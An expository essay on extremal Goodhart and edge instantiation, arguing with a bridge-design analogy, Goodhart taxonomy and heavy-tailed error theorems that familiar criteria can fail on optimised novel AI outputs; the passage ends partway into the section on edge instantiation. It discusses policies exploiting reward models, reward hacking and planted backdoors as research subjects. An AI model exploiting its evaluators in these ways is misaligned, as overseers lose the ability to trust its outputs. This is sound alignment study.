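# Extremal Goodhart and edge instantiation as objections to judging novel AI outputs by familiar criteria

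## The claim that new outputs can be judged by familiar criteria

A hopeful view about powerful AI holds that AI systems may well produce plans, proofs and programs unlike anything people have seen, but that people can still judge these by familiar standards. Extremal Goodhart and edge instantiation, two concepts from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people want, together form an objection to this view. Extremal Goodhart is the failure that occurs when selecting for a high score leads to cases where the score no longer tracks the goal as it did in ordinary cases. Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to lie at an extreme of the solution space, where people would not recognise it as what they meant.

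### Terms, and a bridge

An *output* is anything a system produces that people then judge, such as a plan, proof, program, design or answer. The *generator* is the model or process that proposes outputs, and a description of it gives how often it proposes each kind. A *success criterion* is the standard people hold an output to. Some criteria, such as a proof checker, give only a pass or a fail. Others give a score, such as a human rating or the number a reward model assigns (a reward model is trained on human judgements to score outputs roughly as the humans would). *Intent* is what the people who set the criterion wanted, including what they did not write down. *Search* means proposing many outputs and keeping those that do best by the criterion, whether by sampling, training or planning. Its simplest form is *best-of-n*, which draws n outputs from the generator and keeps the one with the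 highest score.

Suppose a town needs a road bridge, and its engineers have a program, the generator, that proposes designs. The success criterion is an old load test in which engineers park trucks of a set weight along the deck and measure how far the middle sags. The bridge passes if the sag stays under a limit. The intent is a bridge that will stand for eighty years, through frost and high wind, with a marching band on it every summer, but most of that isn't in the test.

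Now the engineers search by having the program propose ten thousand designs, simulating the trucks on each, and keeping the design that sags least. If that design passes the load test but later twists apart in a gale, it is an *unintended pass*, an output that meets the criterion but not the intent. The *intended share* is the fraction of passing outputs that also meet the intent, and it depends on the generator as much as on the test. If the program proposes almost nothing but sound girder bridges, a crude test is enough, because nearly every bridge that passes is one the town wants.

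The *tested region* consists of the kinds of output on which people have checked the criterion against the intent. This requires somebody to have found out, independently of the criterion, whether the outputs did what people wanted, and to have compared this with the criterion's results. Engineers can do this for girder bridges because old records show which bridges passed and which of those still stand. They have no records for a very light lattice of carbon fibre. It is not obvious in advance where one kind of output ends and another begins. A girder bridge in an unusual colour belongs with the old ones, but the same girders at twice the span may not.

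In machine learning, the tested region can be quite narrow. Engineers often use a reward model to train a language model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that a reward model trained alongside one policy may stop being effective when used to train a completely new one. Any good record such a reward model has comes from judging the outputs of a single policy.

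People can also test a criterion deliberately. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023), an alignment researcher then at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, proposed a way to do this when nobody has the right answers. Researchers take a real response, plant a subtle flaw in it, show evaluators either the original or the flawed version at random, and count how often they find the flaw. Someone in the audience objected that evaluators might learn to spot tampering in general. Leike accepted the point and said that planted flaws should look like ones that arise naturally. That seems right, though it's hard to see how anyone could ensure this for a kind of output that doesn't exist yet.

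### The argument

The optimistic argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system may produce outputs of a kind nobody has seen before.
2. The questions people ask about those outputs are old ones: is it correct, and does it reach the goal?
3. Judging an output is easier than producing it, and skill at judging carries over to new cases better than skill at producing does.
4. So evaluation stays reliable in the places where generation is new.

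Few people would dispute that the outputs may be novel and the questions old. "Will it hold?" is a fair question about any bridge, including one made of a new material. The argument depends mostly on its premise about judging, which conflates the claim that judging takes less time than designing with the claim that familiar ways of judging generalise to new designs. Checking a bridge takes a day and designing one takes a year, and that would remain true even if engineers could learn nothing about lattices from the sag of the deck. The argument also moves from a comparative claim to an absolute one. Engineers could be better at judging new bridges than at designing them and still be bad at both.

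### Millidge's five reasons

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave an unusually direct defence of the premise in 2024, prompted by an offhand conjecture in a paper on RLHF that the reward model usually generalises better than the policy. Millidge contrasted this with the common pessimistic argument that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations further than its good behaviour. If so, a system might start out well-behaved but, as it improves, end up optimising a distorted copy of its original goal. Millidge thought the reverse was more likely and gave five reasons.

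Millidge's most empirical argument is that reward models are small and easy to train. Often the reward model is only a simple layer attached to a large language model and trained without serious effort, yet it works. Millidge adds that language models already judge situations as ethical or unethical about as well as people do.

There is decent evidence that verifiers are easier to learn than policies, at least on some problems. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why training a reward model helps. Engineers could train a language model directly on people's preferences between pairs of answers, but they usually fit a reward model to those preferences first and then train the language model against it. The extra step can lose information but cannot add any. Swamy and colleagues proved that both methods produce the same policy under idealised assumptions,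 chiefly that reward models and policies can represent the same set of functions. In practice, the two-step method does better. Of the explanations they examined, the one that held up best was that the reward model is simpler to learn from the preference data, and that the later training then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple verifier.

Still, calling reward models small is a little misleading. Engineers commonly build one by taking the whole language model and replacing its last step, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities, with a small layer that outputs a single number. Swamy and colleagues observe that such a reward model is at least as complex as the policy.

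*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to check responses while its chance of writing a correct one grows by at most a constant factor. The model becomes a verifier with margin $\delta$, meaning that for every valid prompt it scores every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. In an accompanying experiment, Pythia-1B, a small language model, also learned to check Hamiltonian cycles (routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start) without learning to find them. The definition of a verifier covers every incorrect response, however strange, so a reward model that met it would never pass an unintended output, as long as "correct" captures the intent. Whether a reward model can get close to that from a finite set of examples is a separate question, and the one that matters for new outputs.

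The evidence on that point is less favorable to Millidge's position. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies language models that act as judges and write out their verdicts. Judges with higher accuracy on familiar data did not always produce better policies when used for training. In one comparison, a judge from step 250 of its own training, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a stronger policy than a later, more accurate version of the same judge. One hypothesis in the paper, which the experiments did not test directly, is that a judge can learn reasoning that fits its training labels but become unreliable once the policy's outputs shift.

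Millidge's next reason is that a judge who isn't sure whether something is good can assume it is bad and usually lose little. A generator can't do this, because it has to handle uncertainty in precisely the right way to reach a goal. Millidge grants that this caution is often a poor rule for an agent that has to explore, but thinks it suits alignment, where nobody wants to explore far into unknown values.

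Under this rule, the town's engineers reject any lattice they don't understand. That is safe, but it also throws away much of what they wanted the design program for. The bigger worry is that the rule applies only when an engineer has doubts. An engineer who is puzzled by a design can send it back or ask for a simpler one, but will sign if the sag is reassuringly small and nothing seems puzzling. So the rule helps only if designs that pass in unintended ways tend to look doubtful. Search keeps the designs with the best scores, which are the least likely to trouble someone who goes by the score.

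Millidge gives three more reasons. The first comes from complexity theory, where checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. Millidge also holds that almost all human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to get it, and very few from mistaking bad outcomes for good ones. Finally, young children know what they like, even in situations new to them, well before they can bring it about.

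John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, draws a different conclusion from the same human world in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). Wentworth claims that if you pick a random object in an ordinary house, such as the keyboard, chair or refrigerator, and research it deeply, it will usually turn out to be bad in some way that the buyer didn't notice, that makes the buyer's life worse, and that would have been worth paying to fix. Wentworth has often had a sore neck at a desk, and found only after some examination that the chair, desk and screen were placed so that looking at the screen meant holding the neck at an awkward angle. A commenter on the essay listed technologies, including zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil, whose faults people found only by building and selling them.

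Other commenters replied that this misses the point, because finding out whether a chair is comfortable is still much easier than building one. That's true, but again it doesn't show that the judgment is reliable. A buyer who is better at judging chairs than building them can still end up with a sore neck. The observation about children seems to me weaker evidence than either side needs, since most of what is new to a child is not new to human beings.

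Millidge concedes that even a reward model that generalises well may have adversarial failures. A policy can find them if engineers let it optimise directly against the reward model without restraint and there is a large gap in power between the two models, which Millidge takes to be typical of current systems. So on this account, too, a judge's reliability depends on how the outputs were produced or selected. The load test may work well on a lattice drawn at random but badly on the best of ten thousand.

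### Evaluation is easier than generation

Leike (2022) made the general form of the claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, arguing that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers can assess work in a fraction of the time it takes to do, and if they couldn't, promotions and firings would be more or less random.

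Leike's quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that writing a paper takes more than a thousand hours, while four reviews at three hours each take twelve. Yet committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the top-rated papers 94% of the time. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since the conference rejects most papers. More importantly, the figures measure how consistently committees apply the criterion, not whether accepted papers advance knowledge, which is presumably the intent. Leike claims only that the principle holds for the task of writing a paper that is accepted.

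Leike also lists exceptions. Signing one's own name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't evaluate them without a laboratory, and the market fills up with poor ones. Inputs constructed by an adversary may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, someone can plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the randomness during its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it. If reviewers are afraid to run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

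Paul Christiano, whose work helped to establish RLHF, stated the claim more strongly. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) responded to Eliezer Yudkowsky's doubts that people could check AI contributions to alignment research, writing that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". In a concession much like Millidge's, he also wrote that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. He puts more hope in reward functions that get smarter in parallel with the system in training. These views are consistent, because checking can be easy in nearly every field even if no fixed check stays reliable under unlimited search.

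More recent statements of the claim tend to spell out its conditions. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. For Wei, a task is easy to verify when people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the check correlates tightly with the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked. An example is packing eleven unit hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, the sort of problem that Google's AlphaEvolve system works on by proposing candidates and scoring them. Wei also gives cases where a solution is easier to propose than to verify. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

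The tested region matters for the condition about correlation. Wei's example of an easy check is a large website, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly see is working. A layperson can't see whether it leaks passwords. For bridges, the load test is fast and gives a ranking, but the engineers know how well it correlates with quality only from past bridges.

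Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, have since measured the gap between judging and producing in creative writing, which has no answer key. By their definition, a model has a generation-verification gap if, for some $N$, the story it picks out of $N$ of its own is better on average than a single story it writes. They had small Qwen3 models compare their own stories in pairs, kept the story with the most wins, and used GPT-5.2 as the measure of true quality. The chosen stories beat single draws from $N = 2$ onwards, and the advantage grew with $N$. It was also larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

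This is good evidence that models can judge stories better than they write them. It's weaker evidence for reliability on new kinds of output, because the definition requires only a gap at some $N$, and the stories all come from the model's ordinary range. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model hard against a fixed rubric, its reward rose steadily but its stories did not consistently improve. The evidence is more mixed for factual questions, even without hard training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one earlier study that found no gap on a standard set of factual questions and another that found generation outpacing verification on a different class of task. It argues, however, that the gap for facts is real and that the null result has another explanation.

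*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) defines a good verifier as one that accepts only what is true, takes far less work than generating a candidate, and keeps both properties when someone trains a generator against it. According to the paper, verifiers like this exist today only in formally grounded domains, such as proof checking, program execution and the rules of games, and human raters, reward models and AI judges all fail under enough optimisation. This division may be too neat, since a program can run without error and still not do what anyone wanted. But the paper is right to focus on whether a verifier stays reliable under optimisation.

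In *Alignment is not solved*, written in January, Leike (2026) says that alignment increasingly looks solvable, partly because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Leike expects this to hold for an AI system that does alignment research at a human level, because the people checking it are experts in that field. Beyond that level, Leike writes, the work would feel like improving a score on an evaluation that one can't look at and doesn't fully trust. The argument in its current form therefore depends on evaluators understanding the output, which is a stronger requirement than having a familiar criterion to apply to it.

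### The halting example

Both Millidge and Leike appeal to complexity theory. Roughly, P is the class of computational problems that are quick to solve, and NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

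Wentworth objects that this evidence comes from a biased sample, because problems get into NP by being easy to check. The theory therefore supports only the much weaker claim that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, which means it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Such a program is trivial to write, but verifying that an arbitrary program halts is uncomputable, meaning that no method gives the right answer for every program. Running a program may not settle the question, because one that hasn't stopped after a year might still stop later or might run forever.

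The obvious reply is that people only have to verify the program they are given, and they can insist on one that is easy to verify. If someone delivers a program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops when it finds one, the customer can reject it and ask for another. A participant in the discussion compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches high. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. The engineers can likewise ask for a bridge so plainly strong that no one needs to argue about it.

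Another, more technical reply is that verification is never harder than generation if one can freely choose the proof system. If an algorithm for a given decision problem finds a proof whenever one exists and reports failure otherwise, one can define a new proof system in which every proof is blank and checking means running that algorithm. Verification in the new system then takes no more computation than generation did in the old one. This is correct, but "generation" here means finding a proof about a program that someone else has fixed, while in Wentworth's example it means choosing the program. An AI system that proposes plans or designs is also choosing, so his example is closer to the case at issue.

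The choice matters most when something pushes it in a bad direction. Defenders of the counterexample answered that verification gets hard when there is an adversary, explicit or not, because the check must then work on whatever input the adversary picks. Being able to try again is less reassuring if each new attempt comes from a process that looks for cases that fool the customer. One participant replied that the same principle applies again, since finding a software vulnerability is hard but confirming one that somebody points out is usually easy, and other AI systems can point them out. As evidence, the participant cited entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, which laypeople can recognise fairly quickly once someone shows them the trick. The sceptics said that people would mostly fail to notice the really hard cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence that there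 are none.

The halting example refutes the claim that verification is always easier, but it doesn't show that the outputs people actually ask for are hard to verify. The reply about the instance at hand holds as long as the customer can tell a clear case from an unclear one, so it doesn't cover an output that only looks like a clear case.

### A familiar question about an unfamiliar thing

Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the word "familiar". A criterion can be a familiar question even when people apply it to unfamiliar things. "Will this bridge hold?" means the same for a carbon lattice as for a row of girders. Engineers answer it indirectly, by parking trucks on the bridge and measuring the sag. They trust this test because girder bridges that sagged only a little have held. Optimists are right that the question and the test are both familiar, but whether a small sag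 also shows that a carbon lattice will hold depends on the lattice.

Sometimes the link holds for every possible output. A proof checker applies the same rules to every line of a proof, so a bizarre proof of ten million lines is as certain as a short one, provided it proves the statement people wanted. With a reward model, or a human reader's sense that a plan looks sensible, the link rests on past cases, and a new kind of output may fall outside them without any sign of this in the score. The same ambiguity is present in a dispute over whether the image that scores highest for looking like a face would look like a face to anyone. In the town's case, a small sag has meant a sound bridge because heavy, stiff girders produce both, but a lattice can be stiff under trucks and still be light enough for the wind to move.

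## Extremal Goodhart: why a reliable measure fails on selected cases

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart stated the original version, about monetary policy, in 1975. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) argued that the law covers at least four mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) defined them more formally. Extremal Goodhart, the mechanism most directly relevant to new kinds of output, can occur because cases with extreme scores may be very different from the ordinary cases in which people saw the score track the goal.

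Garrabrant's example is height in basketball. Taller people tend to be better players, so height is a decent measure of ability. But a scout who chose by height alone would pick Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. He grew to 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres) because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

People anywhere near Wadlow's height are so rare that they could all be hopeless at basketball without noticeably weakening the correlation between height and skill. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A generator gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the score also rewards a spurious feature and ranks the third answer highest. Over ordinary draws, the score still correlates positively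 with acceptability, because the first answer beats the second on both measures and the third is rare. But training against the score moves probability onto the third answer.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In *model insufficiency*, people learn a simplified relationship between score and goal that is roughly right for the cases they observed, as when they fit a straight line to a curve that bends only outside their data. In a *change of regime*, they learn the correct relationship for the region they observed, but a different one holds elsewhere. For example, wind speed rises with height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer than within it. More careful study of girder bridges might reveal a bend in the curve, which would help with the first problem, but it won't show how a light lattice behaves in a gale.

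### The other three kinds

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind and the hardest to avoid. If a score equals the goal plus random noise, the top scorer is probably good but probably also lucky, so its score overstates its quality. For example, the bridge with the smallest measured sag is likely to sag a little more than the gauge showed. It is still the best choice, because with ordinary noise a higher score means a higher expected goal value, even among the highest scores. This gives a test for distinguishing purely regressional Goodhart from extremal Goodhart, under which the goal can level off or fall, on average, as the score rises.

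*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional kind isn't really Goodhart's law, since the measure was already imperfect and is no worse among the top-scoring cases. Whether or not the name fits, someone who is optimistic about familiar criteria can accept the regressional effect and change their view very little, because the winner is somewhat worse than it looks but the town should still build it.

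Causal Goodhart arises when somebody raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Garrabrant imagines a person who wants to be taller, notices that height correlates with basketball skill, and starts practising basketball. An engineer who props up the middle of the deck before the trucks arrive also raises the score without advancing the goal, whether by mistake or as fraud. This failure goes away if people only choose among cases as they find them, because choosing a bridge doesn't change how it behaves. Extremal Goodhart can still occur under that restriction, even though the lattice chosen from ten thousand designs really does sag very little.

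Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with a different goal, such as a contractor who knows where the trucks will park and strengthens only those parts of the deck. Extremal Goodhart can occur when nobody is trying to fool anyone, so an objection based on it doesn't have to assume that an AI system is deceptive. The two can also combine. Garrabrant notes that an adversary can manipulate a few cases with extreme scores more easily than all cases at once.

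### A worked example

Garrabrant also describes a simple mathematical model, which becomes more informative with numbers in it. Let $U$ be the score and $V$ the goal, meaning a number for how well an output meets the intent. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they correlate at 0.8. On average, then, $V = 0.8U$, so an output that scores 2 has a goal value of about 1.6. Now suppose that only some combinations are possible, namely those within radius 5 of the origin:

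$$U^2 + V^2 \le 25.$$

The materials might impose a limit like this on bridges, if no real design could have almost no sag and also everything else the town wants.

The line $V = 0.8U$ meets the boundary where $1.64\,U^2 = 25$, at about $U = 3.9$ and $V = 3.1$. Beyond that point $V$ can be at most $\sqrt{25 - U^2}$, which falls to 0 at $U = 5$. The output with the highest possible score therefore has the same goal value as an average random draw.

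Without the boundary, a normally distributed score exceeds 3.9 about once in 20,000 draws. The boundary removes most of the points above that score, so the rate inside the circle is closer to once in 80,000. Average $V$ peaks at about 2.7, near $U = 3.65$. This is a little before the corner, because $V$ varies around the line and the boundary cuts off the better outputs first. A $U$ of about 3.65 is also the typical best score among ten thousand draws, the size of the town's search.

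| Number of draws | Typical best score $U$ | Average $V$ at that score | Average $V$ if there were no boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.65 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

So in this model only a large search is harmful, and even the best-scoring of a billion draws is far better than a random one. Someone who checked a thousand ordinary draws would measure a correlation of about 0.8 and most likely see no sign of the boundary.

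But the radius of 5 is arbitrary. With a radius of 3, the line meets the boundary at $U = 2.3$, which an unbounded score exceeds about once in a hundred draws. The example shows that a turn can occur even when the correlation is strong and genuine, but not where it would occur in any real case.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result, called Goldilocks' Law, for agents that maximise a proxy for the true goal. No matter how little information people convey about the goal, some proxy improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. But a sufficiently capable agent maximising such a proxy causes a catastrophe, unless the specification is astronomically long.

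### Errors with heavy tails

The advice to pick the top scorer under regressional Goodhart holds only under a certain condition. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) studied a score $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the goal and $X$ is an independent error. They found that what happens to $V$ as selection gets more extreme depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become improbable. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$.

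Suppose the gauge under the bridge is usually slightly off, but occasionally comes loose and reads far too low. The smallest reading among ten designs probably comes from a stiff bridge, but among ten thousand it probably comes from a loose gauge, and the bridge above it may be stiff or weak. If the errors are normally distributed instead, each further unit of error is so much less probable than the last that a very high score most likely combines a fairly large error with a fairly large goal value.

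Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved both halves of this. If $X$ and $V$ are independent, $V$ has a finite mean, $X$ is heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense, and the tail of $V$ is lighter than that of $X$ by a sufficient margin, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

Accepting only outputs with enormous scores gives the same expected goal value as accepting outputs at random. If instead the tail of $X$ falls faster than any exponential and $V$ has no upper limit, the expected goal value grows without bound as the required score rises.

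They proved a related result about training. Engineers who train a language model against a reward model often add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure, in nats, of how far training has moved the distribution of outputs from the generator's original one. When the reward is heavy-tailed under the original generator, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward at almost no KL divergence. Such a policy behaves normally except that, with probability about $c/t$, it produces an output with a reward above some huge $t$. This raises the average reward by about $c$, and the cost in KL divergence is roughly

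$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\Pr(X>t)},$$

which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, because heavy-tailed extremes weren't all that rare to begin with. The theorem shows that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training would end up somewhere else.

As a commenter on the earlier essay pointed out, "catastrophic" is a strong word for an outcome no worse than not selecting at all. Under independence, the expected goal value can't end up below the average. One of the essay's authors replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model entirely loses an old skill while learning a new one, and that a company whose alignment method did no better than the untreated model would have a real problem. The author added that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall but isn't what they were modelling.

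Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences generated by the chat model Llama 7B. The Pythia scores and the scores for Llama's sequences looked roughly normally distributed, while the distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous. A directed search for token sequences that Starling would score highly found only modest gains. Using the best of them 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. These results suggest that the rewards are not heavy-tailed, though no search can cover the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

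Earlier experiments had found that training hard against a reward model eventually reduces true quality, which shouldn't happen if the model's errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent.

### When the error depends on the goal

Critics of the result first attacked its assumption of independence, which is hard to defend for new kinds of output. One commenter pointed out that an expert's rating of an ordinary research proposal may be quite accurate, but that the rating would no longer track quality at all if the proposal were full of superhumanly clever manipulation. Such an error depends on the content of the proposal, unlike random noise added to every proposal alike.

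Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which making a score more accurate makes the result worse. Suppose the goal value $V$ is normal with variance 1, the error is normal with variance 4, and the score is their sum. If $V$ and the error are independent, the expected $V$ is a fifth of the score, so it is 2 at a score of 10 and keeps rising with the score. Now suppose the error is removed for every output with $V$ outside the range from −1 to 1 and left unchanged inside that range. A huge score then almost always comes from a mediocre output with a huge error, because error no longer raises the scores of excellent outputs. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the expected $V$ at 0. It is actually 1, the top of the noisy range, but their point holds because the expected $V$ still levels off.

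El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, independently reached similar conclusions about tails. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further selection is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. They show that if the size of the error's tail can depend on the goal, selection can drive the expected goal value down without limit, even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal. Their rough guide for thick-tailed errors is that with a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal, selecting more narrowly than about the top half may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few familiar criteria correlate that closely with their goals, though the guide applies only if the tails are thick.

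An error with a lighter tail is not always safer. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, constructed a case with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. They also found a *benign* form, which occurs when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. In this form, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers fades to zero but the goal keeps rising, so a vanishing correlation at the top is not by itself evidence of harm.

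In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show that the expected goal value never falls as the score rises if errors are independent and *log-concave*, whatever the distribution of the goal. An error is log-concave if the logarithm of its probability density never curves upwards, as is true of normal errors. But they also show that normal errors can make picking the top scorer worse than choosing at random if the errors are largest for bad outputs. In one simulation where this form of error made selection fail, the score still ranked pairs of outputs correctly about 83% of the time.

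They then tested 13 reward models on five tasks with known correct answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on a programming task. One involved a Starling 7B reward model, apparently the same one that had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. With that model, the chosen program became less likely to be correct as the search grew. The shape of the score distribution alone was a poor guide to which combinations would fail, since a light tail means that enormous scores are rare but doesn't indicate what sort of output gets them.

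### Why the argument is not airtight

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the general form of the extremal Goodhart argument in *An even deeper atheism*. A slightly wrong measure of value may correlate with true value within a restricted space of options, but extreme optimisation searches a much larger space, where the correlation breaks down. A high score there gives no information about true value, so one should expect the highest-scoring option to be about as good as one picked at random. For a powerful AI system rearranging matter and energy, a random option is presumably worthless.

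Carlsmith adds that this is not an airtight argument that a target must be exactly right under extreme optimisation. It assumes that the correlation breaks down without explaining when or why. He also points out that the argument, as stated, puts no limit on how small a difference in values can be fatal. If any small difference were enough, the argument would also apply between humans, and each person would have to regard nearly everyone else's ideal future as worthless. Carlsmith thinks many people's ideal futures would be much better than that. If so, some imperfect targets still produce valuable results under hard optimisation, and it would be useful to know which.

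The models above support this caution. With independent normal errors, an imperfect score stays useful however strongly we select on it. In Garrabrant's bounded example, strong selection leads back to an average output, as Carlsmith's statement predicts. When error depends on the goal, selection can lead to something worse than average. Knowing that a score is imperfect is not enough to determine which case applies. Edge instantiation, the tendency of top-scoring solutions to lie at extremes nobody intended, is one reason to expect trouble, but it is a claim about the space of solutions and needs its own support.

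Extremal Goodhart, then, threatens a familiar criterion only if the search reaches cases that the testing did not, where an output can meet the criterion without doing what was intended. The criterion doesn't need to give a score. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection as accepting every case above a threshold, which is also how a pass mark works. If the load test passes any bridge that sags less than the limit, the only question is what else besides sound girder bridges can pass.

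Sometimes there is no region where the measure fails, as with a sound proof checker when all that matters is whether a proof is valid. In other cases the region exists but the search never reaches it. A theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw relies on this second possibility. It bounds the gap between the score and the true reward, given a minimum correlation between them under the original generator and a cap on the new generator's *chi-squared divergence* from the original. This measure penalises large increases in an output's probability much more heavily than KL divergence does. Under the cap, the new generator can't do anything the original almost never did, so the guarantee is useful mainly when the original is already capable.

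An engineer who wants outputs that the original generator almost never produces has to extend the testing instead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures it will guide, while noting that stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce performance on the target. The town would therefore have to test whether the designs that win the search, including the lattices, stand up in a gale, using some method other than the trucks.

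## Edge instantiation: why the best-scoring solution can be one nobody meant

Edge instantiation is a reason to expect the highest-scoring design in a search to be strange, rather than an ordinary design with slightly better numbers. Extremal Goodhart is then more than a minor problem, because engineers can't simply rely on their records of ordinary designs. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines someone with an outcome X in mind who gives an agent a scoring function F that sounds as if it should rate X highly. On many kinds of problem, F is highest at an extreme that people would see as a very unnatural X, or not as an X at all.

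The standard example starts with Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile. Engineers could train this goal with pictures of smiling people, and he hoped it would lead the systems to make people happy. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would fill all the space it could reach with molecule-sized smiley faces, since more smiles fit when each one is smaller. Nobody collecting the pictures would have thought to specify a size, because all the faces in them were normal human size.

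This is worse than ordinary ambiguity, because a search for the highest count arrives at the same odd solution every time. An agent that picked at random from the many things "smile" covers might well surprise people, but it would sometimes pick what they meant, and its surprises would follow no pattern.

Yudkowsky places edge instantiation within a broader class that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes this as an AI doing what people ask in a way they didn't foresee, which is destructive but the easiest way to satisfy the request. An AI told to make people smile might manipulate their facial muscles directly. Bostrom classes perverse instantiation as a malignant failure, meaning one that involves human extinction, but the same mechanism can also cause smaller failures. Edge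 instantiation adds a prediction about where the unforeseen solution will be.

The idea assumes that an optimiser doesn't account for what people meant unless somebody has built it to, and that what people want is complex. If it were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring solution would be the one they wanted.

The premise about caring is easy to accept for a program that ranks bridges by how far they sag. It's less obvious for a modern language model, which may represent what the town meant fairly well. That information can improve the designs the model proposes, but it doesn't affect the choice among them if engineers keep whichever design sags least. The premise about complexity fails for some tasks. For example, someone who wants only the shortest route between two villages will be happy with it.

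The highest-scoring solution can also be an ordinary one. If diners rate soups, the best-rated soup probably has a moderate amount of salt, because ratings drop when there is too much or too little. Problems arise when a score keeps rising in some direction and raising it further means losing something people care about.

### What happens to a variable nobody mentioned

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system controls $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

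It may seem odd that a variable should move when the objective ignores it. It moves because it competes for something with the variables that the objective includes. Say that each bridge design has 100 units of material and labour to divide between strength, $s$, which the load test measures, and durability, $d$, which it doesn't. Designs can leave some units unspent, so the feasible ones are those with

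$$s \ge 0, \quad d \ge 0, \quad s + d \le 100.$$

The strongest design has $s = 100$ and therefore $d = 0$. Nobody wanted a bridge that rusts through in a few winters, but this design scores highest because any unit put into durability could have raised the score if put into strength.

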